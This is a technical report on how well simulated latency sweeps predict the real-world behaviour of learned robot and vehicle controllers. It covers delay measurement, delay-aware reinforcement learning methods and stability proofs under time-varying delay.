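# Do simulated latency sweeps show how learned controllers will behave under real delay?

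## Delay in a control loop and what a latency sweep tests

A control loop is a cycle in which a machine measures its surroundings, computes a command, applies it and measures again. Self-driving cars, drones and factory robots run such loops many times a second. In a learned controller, a neural network computes the command. The network learns its rule for turning sensor data into commands, called the policy, from examples or by trial and error rather than from an engineer's equations.

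Every part of the cycle takes time. Delay, or latency, is the time between an event in the world and the effect of the controller's response to it. Developers often check how well a policy copes with delay by running it in a simulator at several artificial delays, a test called a latency sweep. Good results in a sweep may not show how the same policy will behave under real delay on a real machine.

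### Where one control cycle loses time

In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) timed the whole chain from camera to motors on a miniature car. The car's camera streams frames over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a neural network picks a steering angle and a speed. The commands go back over Wi-Fi to a chip that drives the motors. The team synchronised the three clocks involved and time-stamped 528 frames at each stage while the network was driving.

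| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to desktop computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Decoding the image | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Waiting for the policy to start | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Inference (the policy computes) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Car's own chip to motor signal | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| Whole chain | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

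(Each row is a separate statistic, so the columns do not add up.) The policy network accounts for very little of this delay. Frames wait five times as long for the policy to start as the policy takes to compute, and the worst delays come from the radio link that carries the commands back.

The table measures delay from the moment the camera captures a frame, so it leaves out the time between an event and the next frame. With a camera at 30 frames a second, this wait can reach 33 ms. *COLA* (2023), a study of delay in self-driving systems, divides reaction time into the wait for the next sensor frame, the computing time of each module, and the time a frame sits idle behind earlier work.

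The stage that adds the most delay depends on the machine. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a mean of 521.91 ms from perception to decision on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Passing messages between programs took 369.45 ms of that. With large models, inference can take most of the time instead. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed robots on manipulation tasks and found that an agent built on a general vision-language model spent 78% of each episode on inference, compared with 9% for a smaller model that outputs robot motions directly.

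It also matters where the chain ends, because "actuation delay" has no agreed meaning. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a feasibility study of driving from a remote data centre, assumes 3 ms, covering safety checks, post-processing and sending the command over the car's internal wiring. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) also counts the mechanical lag until the road wheels turn. The table above includes delay only up to the electrical signal to the motor, so the true response came somewhat later.

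The effect of a delay depends on how fast the world changes. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 3 m in 100 ms. During the 522 ms of the Autoware measurement, it would travel nearly 16 m before the software reached a decision. Couto and colleagues' car drove itself at 0.15 m/s and moved about 9 mm during its median delay of 59.5 ms. Delay can also make a stable control loop oscillate. A controller that steers from old data keeps correcting after the car has returned to the middle of the lane, so the car overshoots, and the controller then corrects the overshoot late as well.

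### Late, irregular and missing messages

The same total delay can pose different problems for a policy, depending on how it is split between observation and action. Observation delay is the age of the sensor data on which the controller acts, and action delay is the time between choosing a command and its taking effect. Under pure observation delay, the policy lacks current sensor data, whereas under pure action delay it has current data but must anticipate the state in which its command will take effect. Control theorists also separate the two. *Symbolic Abstractions of Networked Control Systems* (2014), for example, has one delay from sensor to controller and another from controller to actuator, and counts computing time in the second.

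Both delays can vary from one message or control step to the next, which is called jitter. The miniature car's commands usually took 3.4 ms to reach the chassis, but one in twenty took more than 65 ms. With enough jitter, a newer command can arrive before an older one, and the receiver must then discard the older one. Packet loss means that a message never arrives, so the machine continues with the information it already has.

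The control period, the length of one control step, can change as well. Couto and colleagues configured their recording pipeline for 10 frames a second and got 7.5 to 7.9. Most of the shortfall came from how the desktop software selected frames. Lost packets explain little of it, since only about 1% of command acknowledgements went missing. In individual sessions, the gap between frames reached 0.4 to 1.04 seconds. During the longest gap, a watchdog timer on the car, which sets the speed to zero after 500 ms without a fresh command, triggered, and the car coasted until frames resumed. For that second, the car's behaviour depended more on the watchdog than on the policy, which a reader would not guess from the median delay of 59.5 ms alone.

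### Why stale data is a problem for reinforcement learning

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of moving from one state to the next, a reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

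$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Safety enters through a second quantity. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c$, for instance 1 for every control step that a car spends across the lane line, and a limit $d$ on its expected sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

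The limit applies to the average cost per episode. With $d = 10$, a policy meets it exactly if it drives nine clean episodes and then spends 100 steps across the line in the tenth. A test may therefore also report a violation rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a set safety budget.

Both frames rely on the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026), a survey of the field, explains how delay breaks this property. Suppose a control step lasts 50 ms and the data are two steps old. The latest observation shows the car half a metre left of the lane centre. If the last two commands were to steer right, the car is already on its way back and more steering to the right will carry it too far. If they were to keep the wheel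 straight, the car still needs the correction. The two cases need different commands but produce the same observation, so a policy that uses only the observation can't be correct in both. An augmented state, which adds the observation's age and the commands sent since it was taken, restores the missing information, at least when the delay has a known bound.

### Simulators that wait for the policy

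A developer who trains and tests in simulation may never encounter this problem. In the standard test episode described in *RoboScope Kit* (2026), the program renders an observation, queries the policy, advances the simulator with the returned action, and repeats until the task succeeds or a step limit runs out. The simulated world stays still while the policy computes its action. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, calls such simulators step-driven. In them, a network that needs five milliseconds gets the same score as one that needs five seconds if both return the same actions.

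Ramstedt and Pal's *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this arrangement to chess, where the board stays still while a player thinks. In their alternative, the environment keeps changing while the policy computes. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) generalises this alternative. Its environment advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then. If the agent hasn't submitted one, the environment applies a default, which is typically to do nothing.

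In CARLA, a driving simulator, the server waits for the client program only in synchronous mode. By default, according to the manual page *Synchrony and time-step*, it runs as fast as possible without waiting. The lag in simulated time then depends on the speed of the test computer, so switching off the waiting does not by itself reproduce the delay of a particular vehicle.

Zhao and colleagues measured how pausing a simulation while the model computes can affect success rates. Their benchmark freezes the physics and times the computation. It then restores the scene and runs it for that long, plus a fixed interface delay, under the commands already in effect before applying the new action. On their tasks, all of which have time requirements, agents built on vision-language models succeeded in up to 19.0% of episodes when the simulation paused for computation and up to 8.2% when computation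 time counted. The success rate of models that predict future states along with their actions fell from 10.0% to 3.8%. Testing only with the simulation paused would not reveal these drops, though they would probably be smaller on tasks where nothing moves until the robot touches it.

A step-driven simulator has no delay unless someone adds it, and whoever adds it has to decide what the machine does in the meantime. In the simulated copy of their car, Couto and colleagues fed the policy camera frames that were a set number of milliseconds old. *SWIFT* (2026), a driving planner tested in CARLA at 100, 500 and 1,000 ms, holds the last throttle, brake and steering commands until the new ones take effect, and only then starts the next decision. At 1,000 ms, the planner therefore acts a second late and also decides only once a second. *Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) lets the tester choose whether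 the robot stands idle during the delay or continues its previous batch of actions. The same number of milliseconds can so affect a controller differently in each of these tests. *PLM-Net* (2024), a method for compensating for steering delay, states that its injected delay is a single total that does not separate computing, communication and actuator delays.

### Three claims from one table

A latency sweep runs one fixed policy at several simulated delay settings and reports its performance at each. Here is an invented example, with 500 simulated driving episodes per row and a constant delay within each row:

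| Simulated delay | Success rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 96% | 1% |
| 50 ms | 95% | 2% |
| 100 ms | 91% | 4% |
| 200 ms | 62% | 19% |

The most modest claim is that the policy succeeds about 91% of the time in this simulator, on this mix of roads, with a constant delay of 100 ms. The only uncertainty in that claim is statistical, roughly 2.5 percentage points either way with 500 episodes. The violation rates at 0 and 50 ms rest on five and ten episodes, too few to show that the 50 ms delay did any harm.

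The sweep did not test 150 ms, so performance at that delay has to be estimated. A straight line between the neighbouring rows gives about 76%, but performance might stay near its 100 ms level until 190 ms or drop sharply at 110 ms, and the table is consistent with both. Above 200 ms, the table has no second row for interpolation. A delay that jumps between 0 and 200 ms averages 100 ms, but neither the 100 ms row nor the mean of the outer two describes performance under that jitter, because the policy faces changes in timing that no row included. Claims about untested delays need other support, such as more test points or a mathematical argument about how fast performance can change.

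People usually want a claim about the real system, such as that the car will succeed about 91% of the time on the road if the network delivers data within 100 ms. To support that claim, the simulator has to be right about everything that interacts with delay. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. They describe communication in simulators as nearly perfect, and note that simulators almost never model the mechanisms that bring a real robot to a gradual stop when packets go missing for long. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) accepts that simulated and real scores may well correlate across many tasks, but maintains that simulation results alone do not permit rigorous statistical conclusions about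 real outcomes. This report examines how far a good sweep supports a claim about the real machine and what further evidence that claim needs.

Couto and colleagues simulated a miniature car on four routes with constant camera delays from 0 to 300 ms, and the policy never left the route. They note that 300 ms is eleven times the median delay of the real camera link. But the longest delay they recorded over the whole chain was 308.1 ms, slightly beyond the sweep, and a constant delay does not reproduce irregularities such as a one-second gap between frames. At the real link's median delay, the simulated car strayed about 2.4 cm from its path on average. The physical car finished its runs without a collision, with a mean error of 3.9 to 6.5 cm on the four routes. The comparison is rough because the two error measures may not match exactly, and the sweep alone is not enough to determine how much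 of the difference comes from irregular delay and how much from the steering, the floor or the camera image.

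## How a policy is trained to use measured delay

The augmented state that makes up for late sensor data has three parts:

$$x_t = (o_t, u_t, \omega_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest observation that has arrived by control step $t$, $u_t = (a_{t-K}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$ is a buffer of the last $K$ commands, and $\omega_t$ is the age of the observation in control steps. A policy with this input is delay-conditioned because it computes its next command partly from the measured delay.

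### From an old observation to the current state

Take a cart on a straight track, with a control step of 50 ms and velocity commands that take effect at once. The newest observation puts the cart at 1.00 m. The last three commands, oldest first, were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 m/s. If the observation is three steps old, the cart has carried out all three commands since then and is now at

$$1.00 + 0.05 \times (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1.05 \text{ m}$$

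If a faulty measurement gives the age as two steps, the same calculation leaves out the oldest command and gives 1.03 m. The observation and the buffer are the same in both cases, and only the age determines which commands to count. A neural network learns by trial and error which command earns the most reward for each combination of inputs, without explicitly calculating this sum. A wrong age therefore leads it to output the command for the wrong position.

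Real machines respond less predictably than this cart, so the augmented state usually gives a probability for each possible current state rather than a single answer. With commands that take effect at once and $s_{t-\omega} = o_t$, the probability is

$$p(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s_{t-\omega+1}, \ldots, s_{t-1}} \; \prod_{i=t-\omega}^{t-1} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Every term on the right depends only on $o$, $u$, $\omega$ and the fixed rules of the environment. The probabilities for the next augmented state likewise depend only on the current one and the new command. The buffer drops its oldest command and adds the new one, and the next observation is either unchanged or a later state, whose probability the same product gives. Earlier history therefore doesn't help predict the next augmented state, which is the Markov property. This argument assumes that the next delay depends only on the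 current one. If a congested network stays congested for a minute, the delays of the past few seconds help predict the next one, and $o$, $u$ and $\omega$ are no longer enough.

Augmenting the state restores the Markov property but doesn't recover the information missing because of the delay. If someone bumps the cart after the sensor records its position, nothing in the augmented state reflects the bump. Even the best possible policy can therefore do worse at longer delays.

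Action delay requires a longer buffer. Suppose that each command takes effect one step late and that the command before the three listed was also 0.4 m/s. The cart then moved at 0.4 m/s for all of the last three steps, so it is now at 1.06 m. The 0.2 m/s command runs next and takes it to 1.07 m, where it will be when the policy's new command takes effect. Calculating this position requires four past commands instead of three. In general, $K$ has to cover the longest observation delay plus the longest action delay.

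A developer has to choose $K$ before training, because a standard network has a fixed number of inputs. Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023) assumed in *DiAReL* that their robot arm's delay would never exceed 0.3 s. At 50 control steps a second, that required a buffer of 15 commands with two joint velocities each, which increased the policy's input from 5 numbers to 35. Longer buffers make learning harder because each observation can occur with more command histories. With ten possible commands and a constant delay of three steps, there are a thousand histories for every observation. In one experiment in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), with a delay of 25 steps, an agent with an augmented state did no better than one that ignored the delay.

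### Random delays and rewritten experience

Most early work assumed a constant delay. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) defined a decision process in which both observation and action delays vary. Its state is $(o, u, \omega, \alpha)$, where the added $\alpha$ is an action delay that identifies the last command to have influenced the observation. If both delays are constant, $\omega$ and $\alpha$ carry no information and can be dropped from the state.

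In this process, the age of the observation can rise by only one step at a time, because the policy keeps its old observation when no message arrives. The age can drop by several steps at once when a fresh message arrives. A simulator that draws a new age independently at every step breaks the one-step limit on increases. It might supply an observation that is two steps old and, one step later, another that is five steps old, even though the receiver should have kept the newer data.

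Standard reinforcement learning algorithms run on the augmented state without changes, but they learn slowly because a command affects the observations only several steps later. Ramstedt and colleagues' Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC) makes use of this delay. Like many algorithms, it learns from stored experience, and the buffers in that experience contain commands from older versions of the policy. If the total delay is five steps, commands chosen from a given moment on cannot have influenced the next five observations. DCAC can therefore replace those commands with the ones the current policy would choose and leave the observations and rewards unchanged. This gives it a stretch of experience that the current policy could have produced.

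From a stretch of $n$ steps, the algorithm computes a target for the critic, the network that estimates future reward (leaving out a term that rewards exploration):

$$y = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n V(x_n)$$

A systematic error in the critic's existing estimate $V$ enters the target $y$ multiplied by $\gamma^n$. With the paper's $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 5$, about 95% of the error remains, compared with 99% for a one-step target. The difference is small, but it recurs at every update.

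On simulated robots with a constant total delay of five steps, DCAC clearly outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, the standard algorithm it is based on. It also did so with delays recorded from a Wi-Fi link between a computer and a flying robot, although no algorithm did well on the four-legged "Ant" under those delays. All the algorithms in these comparisons received the augmented state, so the gain came from rewriting the experience and is little evidence for the value of measuring delay. In a separate test with a constant action delay of one step, Soft Actor-Critic scored close to random without the augmented state but learned the task with it. Because the delay never changed, this test shows the value of the command buffer but not of the age.

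The Wi-Fi recording contained delays of up to a second. Ramstedt and colleagues used 20 ms steps and clipped every delay above 80 ms, reporting no visible effect on performance. They reasoned that a newer message almost always overtakes one that late. This holds for isolated slow messages but not when the whole link stalls, as happened to Couto and colleagues' miniature car during its one-second gap between frames. For real use, Ramstedt and colleagues advise discarding observations whose total delay exceeds $K$ and adding a separate procedure for when more than $K$ such observations arrive in a row.

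### The training loop

Training a delay-conditioned policy in a simulator takes the following steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a delay from the training range, say 0 to 7 control steps.
2. At each control step, the simulator stamps the current observation with the simulated time and puts it in a queue. The observation leaves the queue once its delay has passed.
3. The program keeps the observation with the latest stamp, subtracts the stamp from the simulated time to get $\omega$, and joins both to the command buffer.
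4. The policy computes a command from this augmented state. The command enters the buffer and, if the simulation includes action delay, waits in a second queue before the physics engine applies it.
5. The program stores the augmented state, the command, the reward and the next augmented state. After a batch of such records, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that commands with better results become more likely.

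The delay can stay fixed for a whole episode or change with each message. Malmir and colleagues kept it fixed because they assumed that real delay changes slowly. A policy trained this way practices with every delay in the range, but the delay never changes during a task. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) points out that when delays vary, several observations may arrive in one step, or none at all.

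The choice between constant and varied delay seems to matter. *CALF* (2026), which presents a framework for training policies that communicate over networks, reports that training with a constant 50 ms delay gives only partial robustness, because jitter and packet loss cause most of the performance loss. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), which presents a system for humanoid robots, reports that training with random delay was difficult. Applying a constant delay of one step in half of the simulated environments made training faster and was enough to stop the real robot from jittering.

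A simulator can also compute the reward from the true current state and deliver it immediately, even while the observation is still in the queue, which may not be possible with a remote real robot. Malmir and colleagues found that all three kinds of policy they compared reached higher rewards in training when the reward arrived immediately than when it arrived as late as the observation.

### Training without a delay value

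With domain randomisation, the program varies the delay as above but leaves $\omega$ out of the policy's input. Many robotics projects use this method for short delays. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) draws a command delay of 0 to 10 ms at each reset, and *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a delay of 4 to 36 ms. The policy has to learn commands that work tolerably across the whole range. At 0.4 m/s, the cart moves 4 mm in 10 ms, so a 10 ms range hardly matters. In 300 ms it moves 12 cm, and one command may not suit both the shortest and longest delays.

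A recurrent policy has an internal memory that it updates at every step, so it can in principle infer the delay. If the cart brakes and the slowdown appears in the observations three steps later, the delay is three steps. This method needs no clocks, but it gives the policy evidence of the delay only when the motion changes. If the delay doubles after the cart has held the same speed for a while, the observations don't show it. Alves Neto also notes that recurrent policies are harder to train and sensitive to the length of the training sequences.

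A third option is to calculate the current state explicitly and give it to a policy that needs no delay input. The cart calculation is a simple example, and complicated machines can use a learned model instead. The agent in *Acting in Delayed Environments* does this, and neither of its two networks depends on the delay used in training, so it can also run at other delays. However, prediction errors grow with the delay, and the paper estimates that a better model could raise reward by 20 to 30%. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) combines a learned estimator with a policy that adds small corrections to a conventional controller. At delays of 90 to 290 ms, the mean tracking error was 3.7 cm in simulation and 4.5 cm on a physical arm. The paper attributes the small gap partly to an accurate model of the arm and to the small corrections, so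 the match is not evidence about delay handling alone.

Alves Neto recommends domain randomisation and memory for variable delays, arguing that explicit modelling becomes unreliable when delays are unpredictable. But an unpredictable delay may still be measurable once the message has arrived, and Ramstedt and colleagues' method depends on that measurement. The advice therefore fits best where the delay can't be measured well.

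In *DiAReL*, a policy with a buffer of 15 commands did worse on a simple reaching task after ten million training steps than one with the plain observation, which seems to count against command buffers. Malmir and colleagues conclude that the network could not learn the necessary features in that time. Another possible reason is that the policy never received the age of its observation. With delays anywhere from 0 to 14 steps, it could not tell directly how many of the 15 commands the observation already reflected. The experiment shows that a larger input can make learning harder, but it did not test the full augmented state.

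### Large robot models that compute while the robot moves

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion, take about 100 ms to more than 300 ms per inference on consumer hardware. They therefore produce an action chunk, a sequence of commands for the next several steps, so the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. By the time the new chunk starts, the observation it is based on is out of date. *Homeward* (2026), which is mainly about cameras that have moved from their training position, reports a simulation test of this problem. Existing policies lost 15 to 48 percentage points of success when they acted on observations 0.25 s old, because the robot repeated motion it had already carried out.

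Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, tackle the problem with a method called ARLI. It leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small policy by reinforcement learning to steer it. The large model generates a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it, and the small policy chooses the noise. Its input consists of

- the observation from the start of the inference,
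- the commands that the robot will carry out until the new chunk is ready, and
- a second observation, taken partway through the inference.

The second observation is possible because the model needs the noise only after it has processed the images and the instruction. If an obstacle moves during that processing, the small policy can still account for it.

Zhu and colleagues tested ARLI on three tasks with a real two-armed robot. Inference took ten steps at 60 Hz, about 167 ms, and the second observation was about 50 ms newer than the first. Success rose from around 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 training episodes. Without the additions to the input, the same learning method struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks in that time. These rates are rough because they are averages over the last ten training episodes. A version with only the added commands did about as well as the full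 method on two tasks but failed to reach a high success rate on the third, picking up a bag with both arms. The team also ran simulations at several delays, but adapted ARLI's inputs and trained it separately for each one. The results therefore indicate how well ARLI can learn at a known delay, but not how one trained policy copes when the delay changes.

*RAPAC-DP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recorded demonstrations. The demonstrations don't need to include delay. Suppose a training example starts at step 100 of a demonstration and the drawn delay is seven steps. The policy receives the observation from step 100 and the demonstrated commands from steps 100 to 106, and learns to output the commands from step 107 onwards. On the robot, the policy receives the commands still waiting in the queue instead of the demonstrated ones.

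On a physical arm with a nominal delay of 450 ms, RAPAC-DP succeeded in 60.0% of 90 trials across three pick-and-place tasks. Real-Time Chunking (RTC), a method that keeps successive chunks consistent without retraining the model, succeeded in 28.9%. At 200 ms, RAPAC-DP succeeded in 76.7% and RTC in 70.0%, a difference of only six trials. Without delay compensation, the same robot stood still during each inference. It succeeded in 63.3% and 86.7% of trials on the two tasks with stationary objects, but never picked up the cube on a moving conveyor belt.

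The team also added the parts of the method one at a time in simulation. Shifting the training target to the moment when the chunk takes effect raised success from 27.4% to 70.2% at delays of four to seven steps. Then adding the waiting commands as an input raised success from 61.6% to 87.8% at delays of zero to three steps, but did not change it at four to seven. The number of waiting commands equals the delay, so the policy may have benefited mainly from learning how long the delay was. A version given the delay value without the commands could have settled this, but the comparison did not include one.

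RAPAC-DP was tested only on delays within its training range of zero to seven steps, and the controller made the delay nearly constant by holding early responses until the scheduled step. The results are therefore limited evidence of how it would handle longer delays or jitter, and Wang and colleagues leave jitter to future work. The training data may also be a limit, because demonstrations without delay contain few of the situations that a delayed policy gets itself into. *DelayOPSD* (2026) reports that delay changes a policy's actions substantially in those situations but little on demonstrations.

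### Delay measurements outside the simulator

A simulator generates the delay, so its exact value is available, but on a real machine the delay has to be measured. Ramstedt and colleagues describe how to do this with two timestamps on each observation. The first is copied from the command in force when the sensor made the recording. The controlling computer issued this timestamp, so it can calculate the total delay with its own clock. The second is the time of the recording on the robot's clock, which gives the observation's age only if the two clocks agree. If the cart's clock runs 50 ms ahead of the computer's, an observation that is three steps old appears to be two steps old, and the estimate is off by 2 cm, as in the example.

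Engineers can synchronise clocks closely with standard methods such as the Precision Time Protocol, but not every system does so. Nissov, Khedekar and Alexis (2025), in *Simultaneous Triggering and Synchronization of Sensors and Onboard Computers*, write that timestamping rarely receives the attention it deserves, and that some earlier designs leave the main computer on an unsynchronised clock, which makes closed-loop control much harder. *Boxi* (2025), a study of sensor design for robots, gives the position error caused by a timing error as $e = v \cdot \Delta t$, where $v$ is speed and $\Delta t$ is the timing error. Rotation can also turn a small timing error into a large position error. If a robot is turning at 200 degrees a second, an error of 1 ms shifts a point 25 m away by 8.7 cm.

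Even with perfect clocks, a timestamp may refer to the wrong event. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises subtracting known processing delays, so that a camera's timestamp refers to the exposure and not to the end of processing. The dataset *i2Nav-Robot* (2025) stamped radar data only when the computer received it, because the radar has no synchronisation hardware, and calibrated the fixed offset afterwards. *FoMo* (2026), another robot dataset, measured its camera's offset by filming barcodes that encoded the current time. It also reports latencies of 56 and 60 ms for two inertial sensors. Uncorrected, an offset of that size would make an observation appear more than one 50 ms step too new. Training only on exact delay values does not expose a policy to such errors.

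Knowing the age of the last observation also isn't enough to predict how long the next command will take. On Couto and colleagues' miniature car, the radio link delivered camera frames with far more consistent timing than it returned commands. A policy can therefore receive a precise $\omega$ and still plan for the wrong moment. Holding every command until a fixed time after its computation removes this uncertainty, but makes fast commands as slow as the slowest permitted one. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) introduces ACDA, an algorithm for delays that are unknown when the agent chooses its action.

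The network has to extrapolate when a delay is longer than any it was trained on. If $K$ is seven and the newest observation is nine steps old, the buffer lacks two of the commands needed to work out the current state, and nine was never an input during training. Reporting the age as seven would keep the input within range, but the estimated position of a cart moving at 0.4 m/s would be off by 4 cm. Delays shorter than those in training can also cause errors. In *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (2025), a study of teams of simulated agents, the baseline methods performed worse at delays of zero to two steps because training had not included them. Developers can switch to a fixed rule when a delay is out of range, as Wang and colleagues do by holding the robot's pose until a late response arrives. Whether holding still is safe depends on the task, since a conveyor belt, for example, keeps moving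 while the robot waits.

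## What mathematical proofs guarantee under delay

A mathematical proof can cover every delay in a range, including those a latency sweep leaves out, but only for machines and networks that meet its assumptions. Some of these assumptions are easy to meet with a learned controller, but a hard limit on network delay usually isn't.

### The largest constant delay a loop tolerates

The simplest case is a loop with a single number, $x$, for the deviation from the target, such as a car's distance from the lane centre:

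$$x'(t) = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Without control, the deviation grows if the constant $a$ is positive and shrinks if $a$ is negative. The controller counteracts the deviation with strength $k$, called the gain, but it responds to the deviation of $\tau$ seconds ago. Assume that $k$ is greater than $|a|$, so that the deviation always shrinks when there is no delay.

The loop is stable if every deviation dies out. A trial solution $x(t) = e^{st}$ turns the equation into

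$$s = a - k e^{-s\tau}$$

and the loop is stable when every solution $s$ has a negative real part. Without delay, the only solution is $s = a - k$, which is negative. As $\tau$ increases from zero, stability can end only at a delay where some solution has a real part of exactly zero. There $s = i\omega$, and the deviation oscillates forever at a constant size. Inserting $i\omega$ and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

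$$\cos(\omega\tau) = \frac{a}{k}, \qquad \sin(\omega\tau) = \frac{\omega}{k}$$

The squares of a cosine and a sine add up to 1, so $\omega = \sqrt{k^2 - a^2}$. The smallest delay that satisfies both equations is the delay margin:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2 - a^2}}$$

The loop is stable at every constant delay below $\tau^*$. For $a = 1$ and $k = 2$ (per second), $\tau^*$ is about 0.60 s. Doubling the gain $k$ to 4 cuts it to about 0.34 s. A controller with higher gain brings the car back faster when there is no delay but tolerates less delay, so a test at zero delay can rank the less delay-tolerant of two controllers higher.

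A neural policy has no single $k$. An engineer can instead use the slope of the network's output with respect to its input near the target, but the resulting margin holds only for small deviations. A delay-conditioned policy may also have a different slope at each measured delay, in which case the engineer must calculate a margin for each one.

### Stable at every constant delay, unstable when the delay varies

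It is tempting to assume that a loop which is stable at every constant delay from 0 to 2 s will also be stable when the delay moves around between 0 and 2 s. Louisell (2001), in *Delay Differential Systems with Time-Varying Delay*, disproved this with a loop of the same form as above:

$$x'(t) = -x(t) - 1.5\,x(t-\tau)$$

With $a = -1$ and $k = 1.5$, the delay margin is about 2.058 s. Louisell then let the delay follow a sawtooth, which rises steadily from 0 to $T$ seconds over a period of $T$ seconds, drops back to 0 and starts again. During each period, the delayed term stays fixed at $x_n$, the deviation at the start of that period. The equation becomes $x' = -x - 1.5\,x_n$, and by the end of the period the deviation is

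$$x_{n+1} = (2.5\,e^{-T} - 1.5)\,x_n$$

For $T = 2$, the factor in brackets is about −1.16. The deviation changes sign every two seconds and grows by 16% each time, so after 20 seconds it is about four and a half times as large as at the start. The delay never exceeds 2 s, and its average is 1 s, less than half the margin. A sweep with constant delays of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 s would show a stable loop at each of these delays. The instability occurs for any $T$ between $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ and 2.05.

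When messages arrive only now and then, the age of the newest observation follows a sawtooth, rising until a message arrives and then dropping. With a constant delay of 2 s, the data are just as old but keep changing, so the correction weakens once they show the deviation shrinking. With the sawtooth, the controller has no new data for two seconds, so it keeps applying the same correction and overshoots. Couto and colleagues' miniature car faced this kind of delay during its one-second gap between frames.

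Adding a row with a sawtooth delay to the sweep would reveal the instability in Louisell's loop, but a sweep can test only a few of the endless ways a delay can vary. Louisell proved that the loop can stay unstable even when the delay falls back along a steep slope instead of dropping suddenly. An earlier theorem of Louisell's guarantees stability if the delay stays in the stable range and changes slowly enough on average, but it contains a constant that is impractical to calculate.

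Papachristodoulou, Peet and Niculescu (2007), in *Stability Analysis of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Delays*, calculated usable limits by computer. Their program searches for a quantity, similar to energy, that depends on the loop's recent history and always decreases. If the search succeeds, the loop is stable for every delay pattern within given limits on the delay's size and rate of change. One of their examples is stable at constant delays from 0.445 to 1.502 s, and with polynomials of degree three the method proved stability from 0.45 to 1.38 s. The provable range around the midpoint shrank to 0.89–1.05 s when the delay could change by up to 0.03 s per second, and to 0.95–1.00 s when it could change by up to 0.13 s per second.

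These ranges may be too narrow, since a failed search doesn't prove that the loop is unstable. Even so, the longest provable delay shrinks as the delay changes faster. In a second example, it fell from 4.35 s at a rate of change of 0.1 to 0.35 s at a rate of 0.9. This trend is a problem for networked control, because the age of an observation rises at a rate of 1 whenever no message arrives.

How much a varying delay lowers the stability limit depends on the loop. For $x'(t) = -x(t-\tau)$, Papachristodoulou and colleagues give a constant-delay limit of $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ s and cite work showing that delays varying up to 1.5 s can produce lasting oscillations. That is less than 5% below the constant-delay limit, compared with more than 20% in Louisell's loop. Variation can also stabilize a loop. Louisell describes one that is unstable at every constant delay but stable when the delay follows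 a suitable sawtooth. Papachristodoulou and colleagues call both the destabilizing and stabilizing effects quenching.

### Shields that allow for old observations

A machine that must not hit anything needs more than stability, because a car can cross the kerb before settling in the middle of the lane. A safety shield addresses this problem. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes it as a mechanism that restricts or overwrites the actions of a controller, such as a learned policy, while interfering as little as possible.

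To build a shield, developers model the machine and its surroundings as a game with finitely many states, some of which are unsafe. In each round, the surroundings make a move, such as another car accelerating, and the controller responds with a command. An algorithm marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks any state from which the surroundings can force the game into a marked state, until it finds no more. From an unmarked state, the shield permits every command that keeps the game in unmarked states and blocks the rest.

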